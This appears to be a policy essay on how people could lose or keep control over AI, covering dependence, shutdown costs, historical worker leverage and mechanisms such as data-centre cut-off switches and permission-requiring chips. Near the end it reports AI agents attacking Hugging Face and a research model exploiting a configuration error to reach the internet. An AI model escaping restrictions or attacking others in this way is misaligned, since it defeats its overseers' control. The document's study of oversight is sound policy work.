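In the scenarios so far, people lose control because machines can run without them. People could also lose control by becoming dependent on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, describes how this could happen without a coup or any deliberate surrender. In its account, managers who don't let AI guide their decisions lose to competitors who do. As AI speeds up business, companies need more of it to keep pace. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse.

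Loss of skill may be the hardest part to reverse. People who leave decisions to AI because it decides better than they do get less practice, so AI's advantage grows and they have more reason to leave the next decision to it. A hospital could keep paper forms as a backup for years after the last nurse who knew how to run a ward with them had retired.

Governments may keep the legal right to switch off an AI system throughout, but it becomes more and more expensive to use. Suppose that a regulator finds a fault that has a probability p of causing damage H, and that switching the system off to fix it costs C. If nothing else matters, it should switch the system off when

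p × H > C, or p > C / H.

Suppose H is $1 trillion. If few people use the system and a week without it costs $1 billion, a 0.1% chance of disaster is enough to justify switching it off. If hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it and the week costs $200 billion, the chance has to be above 20%. A sensible regulator would therefore tolerate a risk 200 times as large in the second case.

Real officials would probably wait even longer. If they switched off a system that hospitals relied on, patients might die that day and everyone would know whose decision it was, but nobody could be sure that a disaster would have happened without the shutdown. This helps the system's owner even if the AI never resists, because a company whose software runs hospitals can truthfully tell a regulator that a shutdown would kill people.

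Armies have a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would put its country at risk by removing AI from its defences, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. A hospital, by contrast, can go back to slower methods without an enemy taking advantage.

They compare AI to power grids, which people can't shut off without immense costs. The comparison is good, but it also shows a limit to their argument. Grid operators can almost always cut off some customers to protect the rest instead of shutting down the whole grid, and hospitals have generators. If a regulator can switch off one model, or one dangerous use of it, while other systems take over the essential work, C can stay fairly low even in a country that uses AI for almost everything. The cost becomes prohibitive mainly when many services depend on the same system and have no substitute.

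### Shares, votes and courts

People wouldn't lose their property or their right to vote just because machines did their jobs. Current law doesn't let an AI system own anything, so the profits of an automated power station would still belong to people, and a court could order the company to pay those profits to them.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital wouldn't keep people in control. If AI systems make all the decisions about a business and its owners no longer understand it, they can't use their rights over it well. Such rights can become a formality, as the British monarch's power to refuse laws has. Every act of Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and one who tried would probably lose the power.

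The comparison is imperfect because monarchs lost power to people who wanted it for themselves, whereas an AI system with no ambitions might manage a company for a century and hand it back when asked. The royal family also stayed rich, and people who lost control of their companies might still receive the dividends, which many would be happy with. But the richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so even if ownership worked perfectly, it would protect only a minority.

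Votes are much more evenly spread than shares, and they don't depend on having a job. In the invented economy above, the workers pay only 7% of the tax but could still elect a government that raised the tax on owners. This is probably the best reason to doubt that full automation would turn a working democracy into a petrostate. But an election changes policy only if the losers give up power and officials carry out the winners' decisions. Today, many thousands of those officials could refuse to serve a government that had cancelled an election. If machines replaced them, voters would depend on whoever controlled the machines.

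### Aligned AI as a representative

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. If the AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend, the result could be very good, and refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might steer events towards what they want better than they could themselves.

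Other critics add that people could ask AI systems for advice. Before people agreed to a proposed way of running a government, a good adviser would warn them if it would leave them powerless. Each citizen might also have an AI representative to read new laws, negotiate and object, which would greatly help people who now have no lawyer or lobbyist.

Giving citizens AI representatives is an attractive idea, but most powerful AI systems might work for institutions instead. A ministry's AI could be perfectly aligned with the ministry and spend its time protecting the ministry's budget. A citizen's representative might also have much less computing power than the company it was arguing with. And good advice doesn't help people who can't act on it alone. In Critch's story, the AI warns the board, but the board goes ahead anyway because its competitors are doing the same.

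*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also considers whether people could respond to the problems as they emerged. For many problems, they probably could. Voters would notice falling wages, for example, while governments still needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A slow decline would give people more chances to act than a sudden attack, but they would have to act before losses in the economy, culture and politics had weakened their ability to do so.

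Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. By that standard, a decade of low wages would be bad but reversible, as long as elections still worked and the government could give orders to the owners of the plants. One person's control of an automated army would be much harder to reverse.

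## What has happened when employers or rulers stopped needing workers?

The argument for gradual disempowerment is based on the premise that people have influence largely because institutions need them. If so, workers who can stop production should win concessions, and they should lose influence when an employer or ruler finds a substitute. Past strikes, oil states and mass armies mostly fit this pattern. But some workers had almost no power even though a whole economy depended on them, and many people kept their rights after the original need for their work or service had ended.

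### One night at Samsung

On 23 April 2026, tens of thousands of Samsung workers rallied at the company's chip complex in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, to demand higher pay. Many then skipped the night shift. Output during that shift fell by 58% on the foundry lines and 18% on the memory lines, according to union figures that Jin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*. Clubic attributed these falls to a strike, but the figures cover only the eight hours from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Samsung declined to comment.

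TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026) explains that the figures measure how many wafers moved through the factory, not how many chips were finished. Most wafers that sit overnight can move on the next day, though some spoil if they wait too long. Samsung runs three shifts a day, or about 90 a month, so a 58% fall in one shift is about 0.6% of a month's wafer movements.

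Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* gives the fall on each line:

| Site | Foundry | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giheung | S1: 74.3% | |
| Hwaseong | S3: 67.8% | Line 15: 33.1%; Line 16: 11.3%; Line 17: 13.1% |
| Pyeongtaek | S5: 42.7% | P1D: 23.1%; P2D: 24.6%; P3D: 11.0%; P1F: 10.0%; P2F: 3.2% |

The newspaper attributes the gap to automation. A memory plant makes huge numbers of a few standard products, so it needs little human help once engineers have stabilised the line. A foundry makes dozens or hundreds of different chips at once, so skilled staff have to step in more often.

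Automation plausibly explains the gap between the foundry and memory lines, but attendance could also explain some of it. Nobody has published how many people missed the shift on each line. If half the foundry workers and a fifth of the memory workers stayed away, output could have fallen by different amounts even on equally automated lines. Distance from the rally doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the foundry line in Pyeongtaek had the smallest fall of the three. Falls on the memory lines ranged from 3% to 33%, which is another reason not to treat 18% as the effect of automation.

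Small walkouts had done much less. Samsung said that a one-day strike in June 2024 did not affect production and that fewer people were off than on the comparable day a year earlier (Fortune, 2024). About 5,000 workers joined a longer strike that July. Samsung could apparently cover for a few thousand absent workers but not for tens of thousands.

### What the strike threat won

The union planned a much bigger strike of nearly 48,000 workers for 18 days from 21 May. Samsung prepared by putting fewer new wafers into production and switching some machines to standby, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike*. Stabilising the production lines after the strike could have taken another two to three weeks.

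Even this strike wouldn't have shown how a fab runs without people, because on 18 May a court ordered the unions to keep normal staffing for safety systems and for work that prevents wafers from spoiling. Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action* reports that the order set a penalty of 100 million won (about $66,000) for each day of violation. Some analysts cited by TrendForce (2026) expected automation and these staffing rules to limit the damage.

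The planned strike at Samsung never took place. South Korea's labour minister stepped in on 20 May after talks had repeatedly broken down, according to RTÉ's *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026). Samsung accounts for almost a quarter of the country's exports, so the government had its own reasons to want a deal. The union had asked for 15% of the chip division's operating profit, and management had offered 10%, according to Clubic. They settled on 10.5% in stock and 1.5% in cash, for an average bonus of 509 million won (about $338,000) in 2026, according to B360 (2026). The stock bonus has no cap and runs for ten years if the division meets its profit targets. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that nearly 74% of voting union members approved the deal, which covers about 78,000 employees.

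Those figures imply a total of about 40 trillion won for the first year, or 3.3 trillion for each percentage point. Going from 10% to 12% cost Samsung about 6.6 trillion won that year. One professor had estimated that the strike would cause direct losses of 10–17 trillion won, so it made sense for Samsung to pay. Workers also had power because they could leave for SK hynix, which had paid much larger bonuses the year before. Hellard reports in *Samsung averts strike action with AI-funded bonuses for chip workers* that many did, and that their departures led to a surge in union membership.

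The union's position weakened soon after it won. By 5 June, it had reportedly lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority of workers (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). Workers in consumer electronics thought the deal favoured the chip division, and one of their unions went to court to block it. In November, organisers applied to found a sixth union, which will probably focus on consumer electronics (The Korea Times, 2026, *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts*). Samsung needed its fab workers as much as before, but the workers were less able to act together.

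Other workers can hold up chipmaking too. In June, a strike by drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete disrupted work on new Samsung and SK hynix plants (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). The drivers could delay new fabs this way, though they couldn't stop those already running.

### Did the dispute speed up automation?

*Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) argues that Samsung is automating to escape its union's power. Clubic also says the dispute led Samsung to speed up its plans, but notes that the company's official reasons are efficiency and quality. Samsung gave those reasons, along with safety, weeks before the April walkout.

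Samsung set its target of unmanned fabs by 2030 before the dispute and hasn't changed it. The data-sharing platform that prompted these articles appeared three weeks after the union vote, and Samsung could hardly have connected more than 60 companies to it in that time. The new robotics team that ETNews reported on in November is better evidence that Samsung was responding to the dispute, but the team's purpose is to minimise the manual work left in the fabs, which Samsung already wanted to do. The dispute probably gave Samsung another reason to continue with its plan, but there's no good evidence that it changed the schedule.

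Saleem also suggests that automation could soon end the large bonuses, but the bonus formula makes this less likely. The workers share a fixed percentage of the division's profit. If Samsung cut half of the workers, it would save their ordinary wages, but the bonus pool would stay the same size, so the remaining workers' average bonus would double. This formula applies until the agreement ends in 2035. The union would then have to bargain again, probably with far less power to stop production.

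### A contract that limits machines

American dockworkers used a strike to bargain over automation. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas, in the union's first coast-wide strike since 1977. They went back after three days with a promised pay rise of about 62% over six years, and the two sides set a mid-January deadline for settling the dispute over automation.

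Their contract, which members approved in February 2025, prohibits fully automated port equipment. Employers can introduce semi-automated machines, but they have to agree on staffing and protect union jobs. The previous contract had similar limits, so the union mostly kept and strengthened a protection it had already won.

The dockworkers were in a strong position because their union covered the whole East Coast. A shipping company couldn't avoid the strike by diverting a ship from New York to Savannah, and the West Coast ports were too far away to handle all the cargo. The dockworkers also had political support. President Biden chose not to use his legal power to seek a court order suspending the strike, and Donald Trump publicly backed the union's opposition to automation before the final deal.

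In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union let employers bring in labour-saving machines in return for job guarantees and money for pensions. Shipping containers later removed most of the work of carrying cargo by hand. The remaining dockworkers still won very high pay, because a small crew could now delay a huge amount of cargo. Losing most of the jobs in an industry doesn't necessarily weaken the workers who are left, as long as the work still can't go on without them.

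The East Coast contract shows that workers can use their leverage to slow their own replacement. But it expires in September 2030, and the union will have to win the limits on automation again. If automation has made ports elsewhere much cheaper by then, employers will probably resist harder.

### Coal miners and oil workers

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the historian Timothy Mitchell argues that coal helped workers win democratic rights in Europe and North America, because from the late nineteenth century they could cut off most of a country's energy. Mines employed many people underground, where managers couldn't easily watch them, and the coal reached the cities along a few railways and canals. A strike by miners, railwaymen or dockers could stop factories across the country, and when these groups acted together, governments had to take their demands seriously.

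Oil gave workers fewer chances than coal to interrupt the energy supply. It often rose to the surface under its own pressure, so a field needed fewer people, and they worked above ground under supervision. Pumps and pipelines replaced many of the railway workers. Tankers could also change course at sea, so a company that lost oil from one country could buy it from another. Mitchell argues that American planners used Marshall Plan money to move post-war Europe from coal to oil partly to weaken the miners.

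British coal miners lost much of their leverage between 1974 and 1985 because the government made itself much less dependent on them. In November 1973, miners began refusing to work overtime, and from January the government put most of industry on a three-day week to save coal. When the miners voted for a full strike in February, Prime Minister Edward Heath called an election and lost office. By the time miners struck again in 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations. During the strike, power stations burned much more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike collapsed after nearly a year, even though miners were as skilled as they had been ten years earlier.

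Oil workers have sometimes had leverage, however. In late 1978, strikers in Iran cut the country's oil production by more than three-quarters and helped bring down the shah. A strike in Venezuela in 2002–03 also stopped most production, but President Hugo Chávez fired about 18,000 employees of the state oil company and restored much of the output within months. The Iranian strikers were part of a mass revolution, while Chávez still had the support of the army and many Venezuelans.

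Mitchell's theory therefore explains why some strikes were so powerful better than it explains democracy. The Soviet Union had plenty of coal miners, yet it crushed independent unions for decades. Coal gave workers a way to pressure governments, but they still had to be able to organise and survive the government's response.

### Oil and democracy

Political scientists have tested a related idea, that rulers who can live on oil money don't need to answer to taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to check whether those that relied more on oil exports scored lower on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. He controlled for income, earlier democracy scores, the share of Muslims in the population, and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

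Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross estimated that a country as dependent on them as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points on his democracy scale because of its oil. He also found some support for three explanations: oil states could tax less and spend more on keeping people content, they could pay for more repression, and their people were less likely to move into the kinds of jobs that seem to encourage democracy elsewhere.

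In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the view that countries become less democratic as they rely more on oil or minerals. They followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no such tendency in the long run. Some of their results pointed slightly the other way. They argue that many oil states are dictatorships for reasons that existed before anyone found oil.

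Suppose a kingdom scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil. Oil looks very harmful if we compare the kingdom with a democracy without oil that scores 8, but harmless if we compare it with its own past. If a similar neighbour without oil rose from 2 to 6 over the same period, though, oil may have prevented the same rise in the kingdom. Haber and Menaldo tried to allow for this by also comparing resource-rich countries with others in their region, but the answer depends on whether those neighbours are a good guide to what would have happened without the resources.

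In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined the Haber and Menaldo data and found that oil's harmful effect appears from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, but governments then took over their oil industries. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil does little to free a ruler from taxpayers until the ruler gets the money. However, their result rests on a much shorter period than the original study, and they chose where to split the data with this explanation in mind.

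Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil was associated with somewhat less democracy on average, though the effect varied between regions. Ross concluded in a 2015 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, that oil tends to keep existing dictatorships in power. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker.

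Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the problem. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. The government puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and under a rule from 2001 it tries to spend only the fund's expected return. Politicians could change that rule, but voters can remove them from office.

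Norway's example is encouraging for other democracies, but it doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing its people. Norwegians still pay a lot of tax on their wages, and they staff the hospitals, the army and the oil platforms. Their government had extra income, but it still had these reasons to keep them healthy and educated.

Qatar couldn't run without foreigners, who make up more than nine-tenths of its workforce, but they have little power. They can't vote or form unions, and for a long time most needed an employer's permission to change jobs. The state could deport a worker who caused trouble and let in another. Qatari citizens do only a small part of the work and pay no income tax, but they get free healthcare and schooling and often secure government jobs. They also have little say over who rules them. Their comfortable life without much control is close to a common hope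 for people after full automation.

### Soldiers and votes

Rulers have also needed ordinary people to fight. Sweden's campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote" after the country expanded conscription in 1901, and nearly all Swedish men had the vote by 1909. In 1918, Britain removed the property requirements that had kept about four in ten men from voting, and let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 19-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

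Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) that a ruler can force men into an army but can't easily make them fight hard. Soldiers have more reason to fight for a country that will share its wealth with them after the war, and they are more likely to believe that promise if they will be able to vote.

But conscription often came without the vote. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906, after a revolution. France conscripted men under Napoleon but didn't give all men a lasting right to vote until 1848. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most Black residents from voting. Ronald Krebs, in *Fighting for Rights* (2006), compares the experiences of Black Americans and the Druze minority in Israel and concludes that military service helped minorities only under certain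 political conditions.

War often coincided with unrest, so it's hard to separate their effects and say how many people owe their vote to conscription. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Adam Przeworski (2009) studied extensions of the vote around the world and found that poorer men tended to get it after strikes, riots and demonstrations. Conscription may have made such protests more frightening, because the protesters knew how to use weapons.

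There is better evidence that mass armies affected taxes. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised large armies for the First World War raised their top income-tax rates much more than countries that didn't. They argue that if the state forced poor men to risk their lives, people thought it fair that the rich should pay more.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato et al., 2014) covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century because they could move and supply millions of soldiers. Later, missiles and precision weapons made mass armies less useful, and many countries ended conscription.

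The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and Britain, France and Germany also moved to volunteer armies. None of these countries took the vote away from anyone when it did so. This is probably the best historical evidence that rights can outlast the need for soldiers that helped to create them. Voters had become part of a system of parties, courts and elections, and a government that tried to exclude them would have faced enormous resistance. Top tax rates, by contrast, fell a long way in many countries in the late twentieth century, although the end of mass armies is only one possible cause.

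### What carries over to AI

These cases suggest that human leverage over the AI supply chain will depend at least as much on whether companies have alternatives to their workers as on the workers' skill. A company with spare parts, its own power plant and staff at several sites could hold out against a strike even if it still needed human workers, much as Thatcher's government used its coal stocks to hold out against the miners.

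In the past, the replacements were usually other people, who could eventually make demands too. Chávez's new oil workers could have gone on strike, and Qatar still has to treat foreign workers well enough that more will come. Machines wouldn't normally refuse to work, so an owner who replaced a whole workforce with them would be freer of this problem than any employer has been before.

Earlier changes also affected one group at a time. When British miners lost their leverage, electricians, nurses and lorry drivers still had theirs, and politicians sometimes still needed the displaced miners' votes. If AI and robots replaced people in most jobs within a few years, far fewer workers would have the leverage to support those who had lost it. Even the most extreme oil states are not a precedent for that, because their rulers still depend on soldiers, officials and foreign experts.

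But people in today's democracies would start from a better position than the subjects of a king who strikes oil, because they already have votes, courts and unions. Norway and the end of the draft are reasons to expect democracies to do better than dictatorships, though neither shows how well a democracy would hold up if the state no longer needed taxpayers.

All of this applies to human owners and governments. A hostile AI that had escaped legal control would have no reason to honour a labour contract, and a strike could affect it only by cutting off something it needed. Workers can get more lasting terms from companies if they bargain while the companies still need them. But political rights can last longer than such terms, as with the vote, which Swedish men still have generations after their great-grandfathers won it. The dockworkers' limits on machines expire in 2030 and Samsung's bonus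 system in 2035.

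## Can people still stop AI by withholding what it needs, and how could they keep that ability?

People could still stop AI today, because every data centre depends on electricity, repairs and new chips that people supply. But hardly anyone could do it alone, and withholding electricity, the fastest method, would also affect everyone else who needs it.

A power cut stops a data centre at once, or within one to three days if it has diesel generators. A walkout by technicians would take longer to stop it. If every failure in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training run had permanently disabled a server with eight chips, the cluster would have lost about a fifth of its chips by the end. Many of the failures needed only a restart, so a cluster without technicians would lose chips more slowly than that. If people stopped supplying new chips, AI could run on the existing ones for years.

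| What people withhold | Who can withhold it | When existing AI feels it | Who else it hurts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power to a whole region | Grid operators, utilities, governments | At once, or in 1–3 days with diesel backup | Everyone in the region |
| Power to one data centre | Its utility | The same | Its users |
| Gas for an on-site power plant | The pipeline company, regulators | Within hours, unless it has another supply | Few people besides its users |
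| Repairs in a data centre | Technicians and contractors | Over weeks or months | Its users, gradually |
| Servicing of fab machines | ASML and other machine makers | Over years, though chip output falls much sooner | Buyers of phones, cars and other goods with chips |
| New AI chips | Chip companies, governments | Over years | Chip companies and their customers |
| New grid connections | Regulators | Never, if the data centre is already running | Developers, and towns that want the jobs |

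Cutting power to a single data centre is quick and fairly well targeted, but the utility needs a switch that affects only that customer. Texas requires this kind of equipment for many large new users.

### The Texas cut-off law

An executive at the power company NRG recalled in Utility Dive that a winter storm in February 2021 left millions of Texan households without power while nearby factories kept running. A committee of the Texas Legislature later backed a bill to make large users share such cuts. The bill, *S.B. No. 6*, passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 103 votes to 25, and took effect in June 2025.

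Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires a utility to be able to cut off a large new customer when the grid runs short of power, and to install any equipment needed for this before the customer connects. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* uses the nickname "kill switch". City-owned utilities can add stricter rules, according to COMPASS's *Senate Bill 6* (2025), a guide from the University of Texas.

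The law is narrower than its nickname suggests. It applies only to customers who connected after 31 December 2025, and only while the grid operator is ordering blackouts because of an electricity shortage. It gives nobody the power to disconnect a data centre on the grounds that the AI inside it is dangerous.

It also cuts off only grid power, which doesn't necessarily stop the computers. A separate rule covers large users whose backup generators can meet at least half of their demand. In an emergency, they can be told, on the grid operator's instructions, to run those generators or use less electricity. A data centre with enough generators could comply without switching off any chips.

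The hardest part of a cut-off system is probably installing the equipment, and Texas is doing that. The legislature could later allow the equipment to be used for another reason, such as a court order.

### The pause on new connections

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop approving grid connections for new data centres until they had audited the projects. Large users had asked the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). About 90% of the requests came from data centres. Some were probably duplicates, since a state law, S.B. 6, requires developers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas.

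Threatening to withhold connections seems to have got data-centre firms to report their water and power use. When the state's utility commission earlier asked 377 firms for this information, only 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Abbott then ordered regulators to reject any project that didn't supply it. By 5 November, ERCOT had responses from 93% of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The two surveys went to different groups, but it's hard to explain a jump from 7% to 93% without the threat.

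The pause didn't affect data centres that were already running. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that it could delay about 300 large planned data centres, and noted that it didn't cover many others. Jacobs writes that projects with their own power were exempt, as were those outside ERCOT's area, such as in El Paso, where Meta is installing its 813 gas generators. Exempting projects with their own power gives developers another reason to build power plants, which would leave the next governor with less leverage.

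Abbott also had trouble stopping other approvals. In September, he told the state's environmental agency to pause its permits for data centres, but in October campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended them. To enforce the order, it had to shut down its automated filing system and ask for paper applications that staff could review.

The agency resumed its reviews in November and soon approved an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed stricter rules. New York imposed a moratorium on large data centres in July. Only a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction in a June poll cited by KSL's *Texas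 governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*.

Voters can therefore still slow AI's growth through the permits it needs. But opponents in Texas mostly worried about water, pollution and the power grid. They would have much less reason to object to a quiet data centre with cheap, clean power, even if the AI inside it were more dangerous.

### Chip export controls

Governments have used chips as leverage mainly against each other. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just within the limits, and a year later the government tightened the rules. But in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds.

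These controls made the best chips harder to get in China, but they also encouraged Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and develop their own equipment. In Emerson's terms, a country that withholds something gives the other side a reason to look for alternatives. China used its own chokepoint in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which many machines need. It then suspended its broadest restrictions after a deal with Trump.

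Export controls give people much less leverage over AI itself, because they affect who has AI chips more than how many there are. As long as TSMC can't keep up with demand, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China will probably go to a data centre somewhere else.

### The companies that paused themselves

The quickest restraints on AI in 2026 came from the companies that own it. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing development of new models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and there was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic said at the end of August that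 it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and fixed the flaws they found. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. They hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

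These pauses are good evidence that an owner can stop training when it wants to, but not that anyone else could force it to stop. No regulator or union ordered them, and OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to restart. It paused only training and internal use of the models, which is much easier than withdrawing a service that hospitals and banks rely on.

### Counting the people AI needs

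Workers, voters and governments can't protect their leverage without knowing how much they have. In the debate with Lee, Cotra proposes tracking how many people AI still needs as that number shrinks.

A government could collect the figures for each step when it issues permits, much as Texas did in its audit, and also ask how many other people could do the same jobs. The paperwork would be cheap compared with a new fab or data centre. But a list of the people AI can't do without would also help anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten them, so the government should publish only totals.

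Counting alone doesn't keep anyone necessary. Governments would also have to decide in advance how low they would let the number go, and act well before it got there. Suppose that the number halves every six months, that a government needs three years to respond, and that it wants at least 10,000 people to remain necessary. The number would halve six times while the government prepared, so it would have to start at

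10,000 × 2⁶ = 640,000.

At that point, AI would still seem to depend on an enormous number of people, and a politician who called for action would probably sound alarmist.

### Steps that only people may do

A government could also reserve certain steps for people, such as restarting a data centre after a shutdown or approving a new fab. These workers' wages would be a tiny share of a data centre's revenue, but delays could cost a lot. A one-gigawatt data centre that earns $10 billion a year loses over $1 million for every hour it is down.

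However, a law that requires people to do a job doesn't make them hard to replace. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own cars since 1949, so its petrol stations must employ attendants. Those attendants have very little power, because the pumps would work without them and the legislature could drop the rule, as Oregon did with a similar one in 2023.

A step reserved for people gives them leverage only if the machines stop when nobody does it. Some trains brake automatically unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal. A data centre could likewise shut down safely unless someone on site renewed its permission to run each day. Under S.B. 6, by contrast, some deals for an existing power plant to supply a new data centre directly go ahead automatically if regulators miss their deadline for a decision.

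People also need to understand what they are approving. If an AI system has been right 10,000 times in a row, a tired inspector will probably approve its next request without reading it.

### Keeping the skill to take over

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this happens. Engineers automate a process partly because they think operators are unreliable, then expect those operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even highly motivated people can watch a screen closely for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators also lose their skills when they no longer run the process themselves.

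Bainbridge warned that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned their jobs by running the plants manually, and that later operators wouldn't have this experience. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. She suggested letting operators take control briefly in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator.

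Ukraine's power companies needed these skills on 23 December 2015, when hackers opened circuit breakers at three of them and cut off about 225,000 customers. The hackers also disabled some of the equipment for controlling substations remotely. Workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. Repairing the control systems took much longer.

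They could do this because the breakers worked by hand and the crews knew how to use them. A utility that had removed its manual controls and cut most of its field crews would have had far more trouble. The attackers in Ukraine were people, but a country would need the same skills to keep its grid running after switching off an AI system that managed it. Without those skills, its threat to switch the system off wouldn't be very credible.

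Regular practice at working without AI needn't reduce output much. If a utility ran its grid without AI for four days a year and was 5% less efficient on those days, it would lose about 0.05% of its yearly output. It would also find out which jobs its staff could no longer do, while it could still turn the AI back on.

### Power plants at data centres

A utility can't shut down a data centre that produces its own electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that blocking one path to disaster may leave others open. A law that lets officials cut off a data centre's electricity therefore has to cover every power supply. A government could refuse permits for on-site power plants unless officials had a way to disconnect them from the computers. For a gas plant, it could also keep the authority to close the pipeline.

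Under S.B. 6 in Texas, when a new data centre wants power directly from an existing plant, the grid operator, ERCOT, has up to 120 days to study the plan, and regulators can require the data centre to use less electricity in emergencies. But this rule covers only plants that were operating and registered with ERCOT by September 2025. It doesn't cover new plants that developers build for their own data centres, which weaken the utility's leverage most.

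The equipment for disconnecting an on-site plant would be cheap, but a mistaken shutdown could be expensive. At $10 billion a year, three days offline would cost the owner about $82 million. If officials can operate the switch remotely, hackers could use it too, as could a politician who wanted to punish a company. A manual switch is safer from hackers, but someone has to reach it. If guards or robots loyal to the owner blocked the gate, the government would still need the police.

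### Chips that need permission

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said, and the chips would report their own location. A chip could show that it was near a trusted computer by replying quickly to that computer's signals. If the signals travel through fibre-optic cable, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most about 204 kilometres away. This is often enough to show which country it is in.

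They also suggest chips that need regular permission to keep working. If every chip needed a new digital signature each month, whoever issued the signatures could stop AI within a month, whereas withholding new chips would take years. Older chips without this feature would keep running, but they would soon matter less. If the number of AI chips doubled every year, only an eighth would predate the requirement after three years.

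Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these features wouldn't be completely secure, and recommend them as an addition to inspections. A bigger problem is that a single company or government controlling the signatures could threaten every user of the chips, and foreign customers would look for another supplier. Several countries could each hold part of the key so that none could control the chips alone, but they might disagree in an emergency. The arrangement would also give leverage to a few officials rather than to workers or voters.

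### Factories that can't copy themselves

The "mule" in the 1980 lunar study, a factory that lacks something it needs to reproduce, could be a model for regulating automated industry. A government could require every robot factory to get a vital part, such as its control electronics, from a separate plant staffed by people. Around 2000, the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, similarly recommended that microscopic machines should not be able to copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment.

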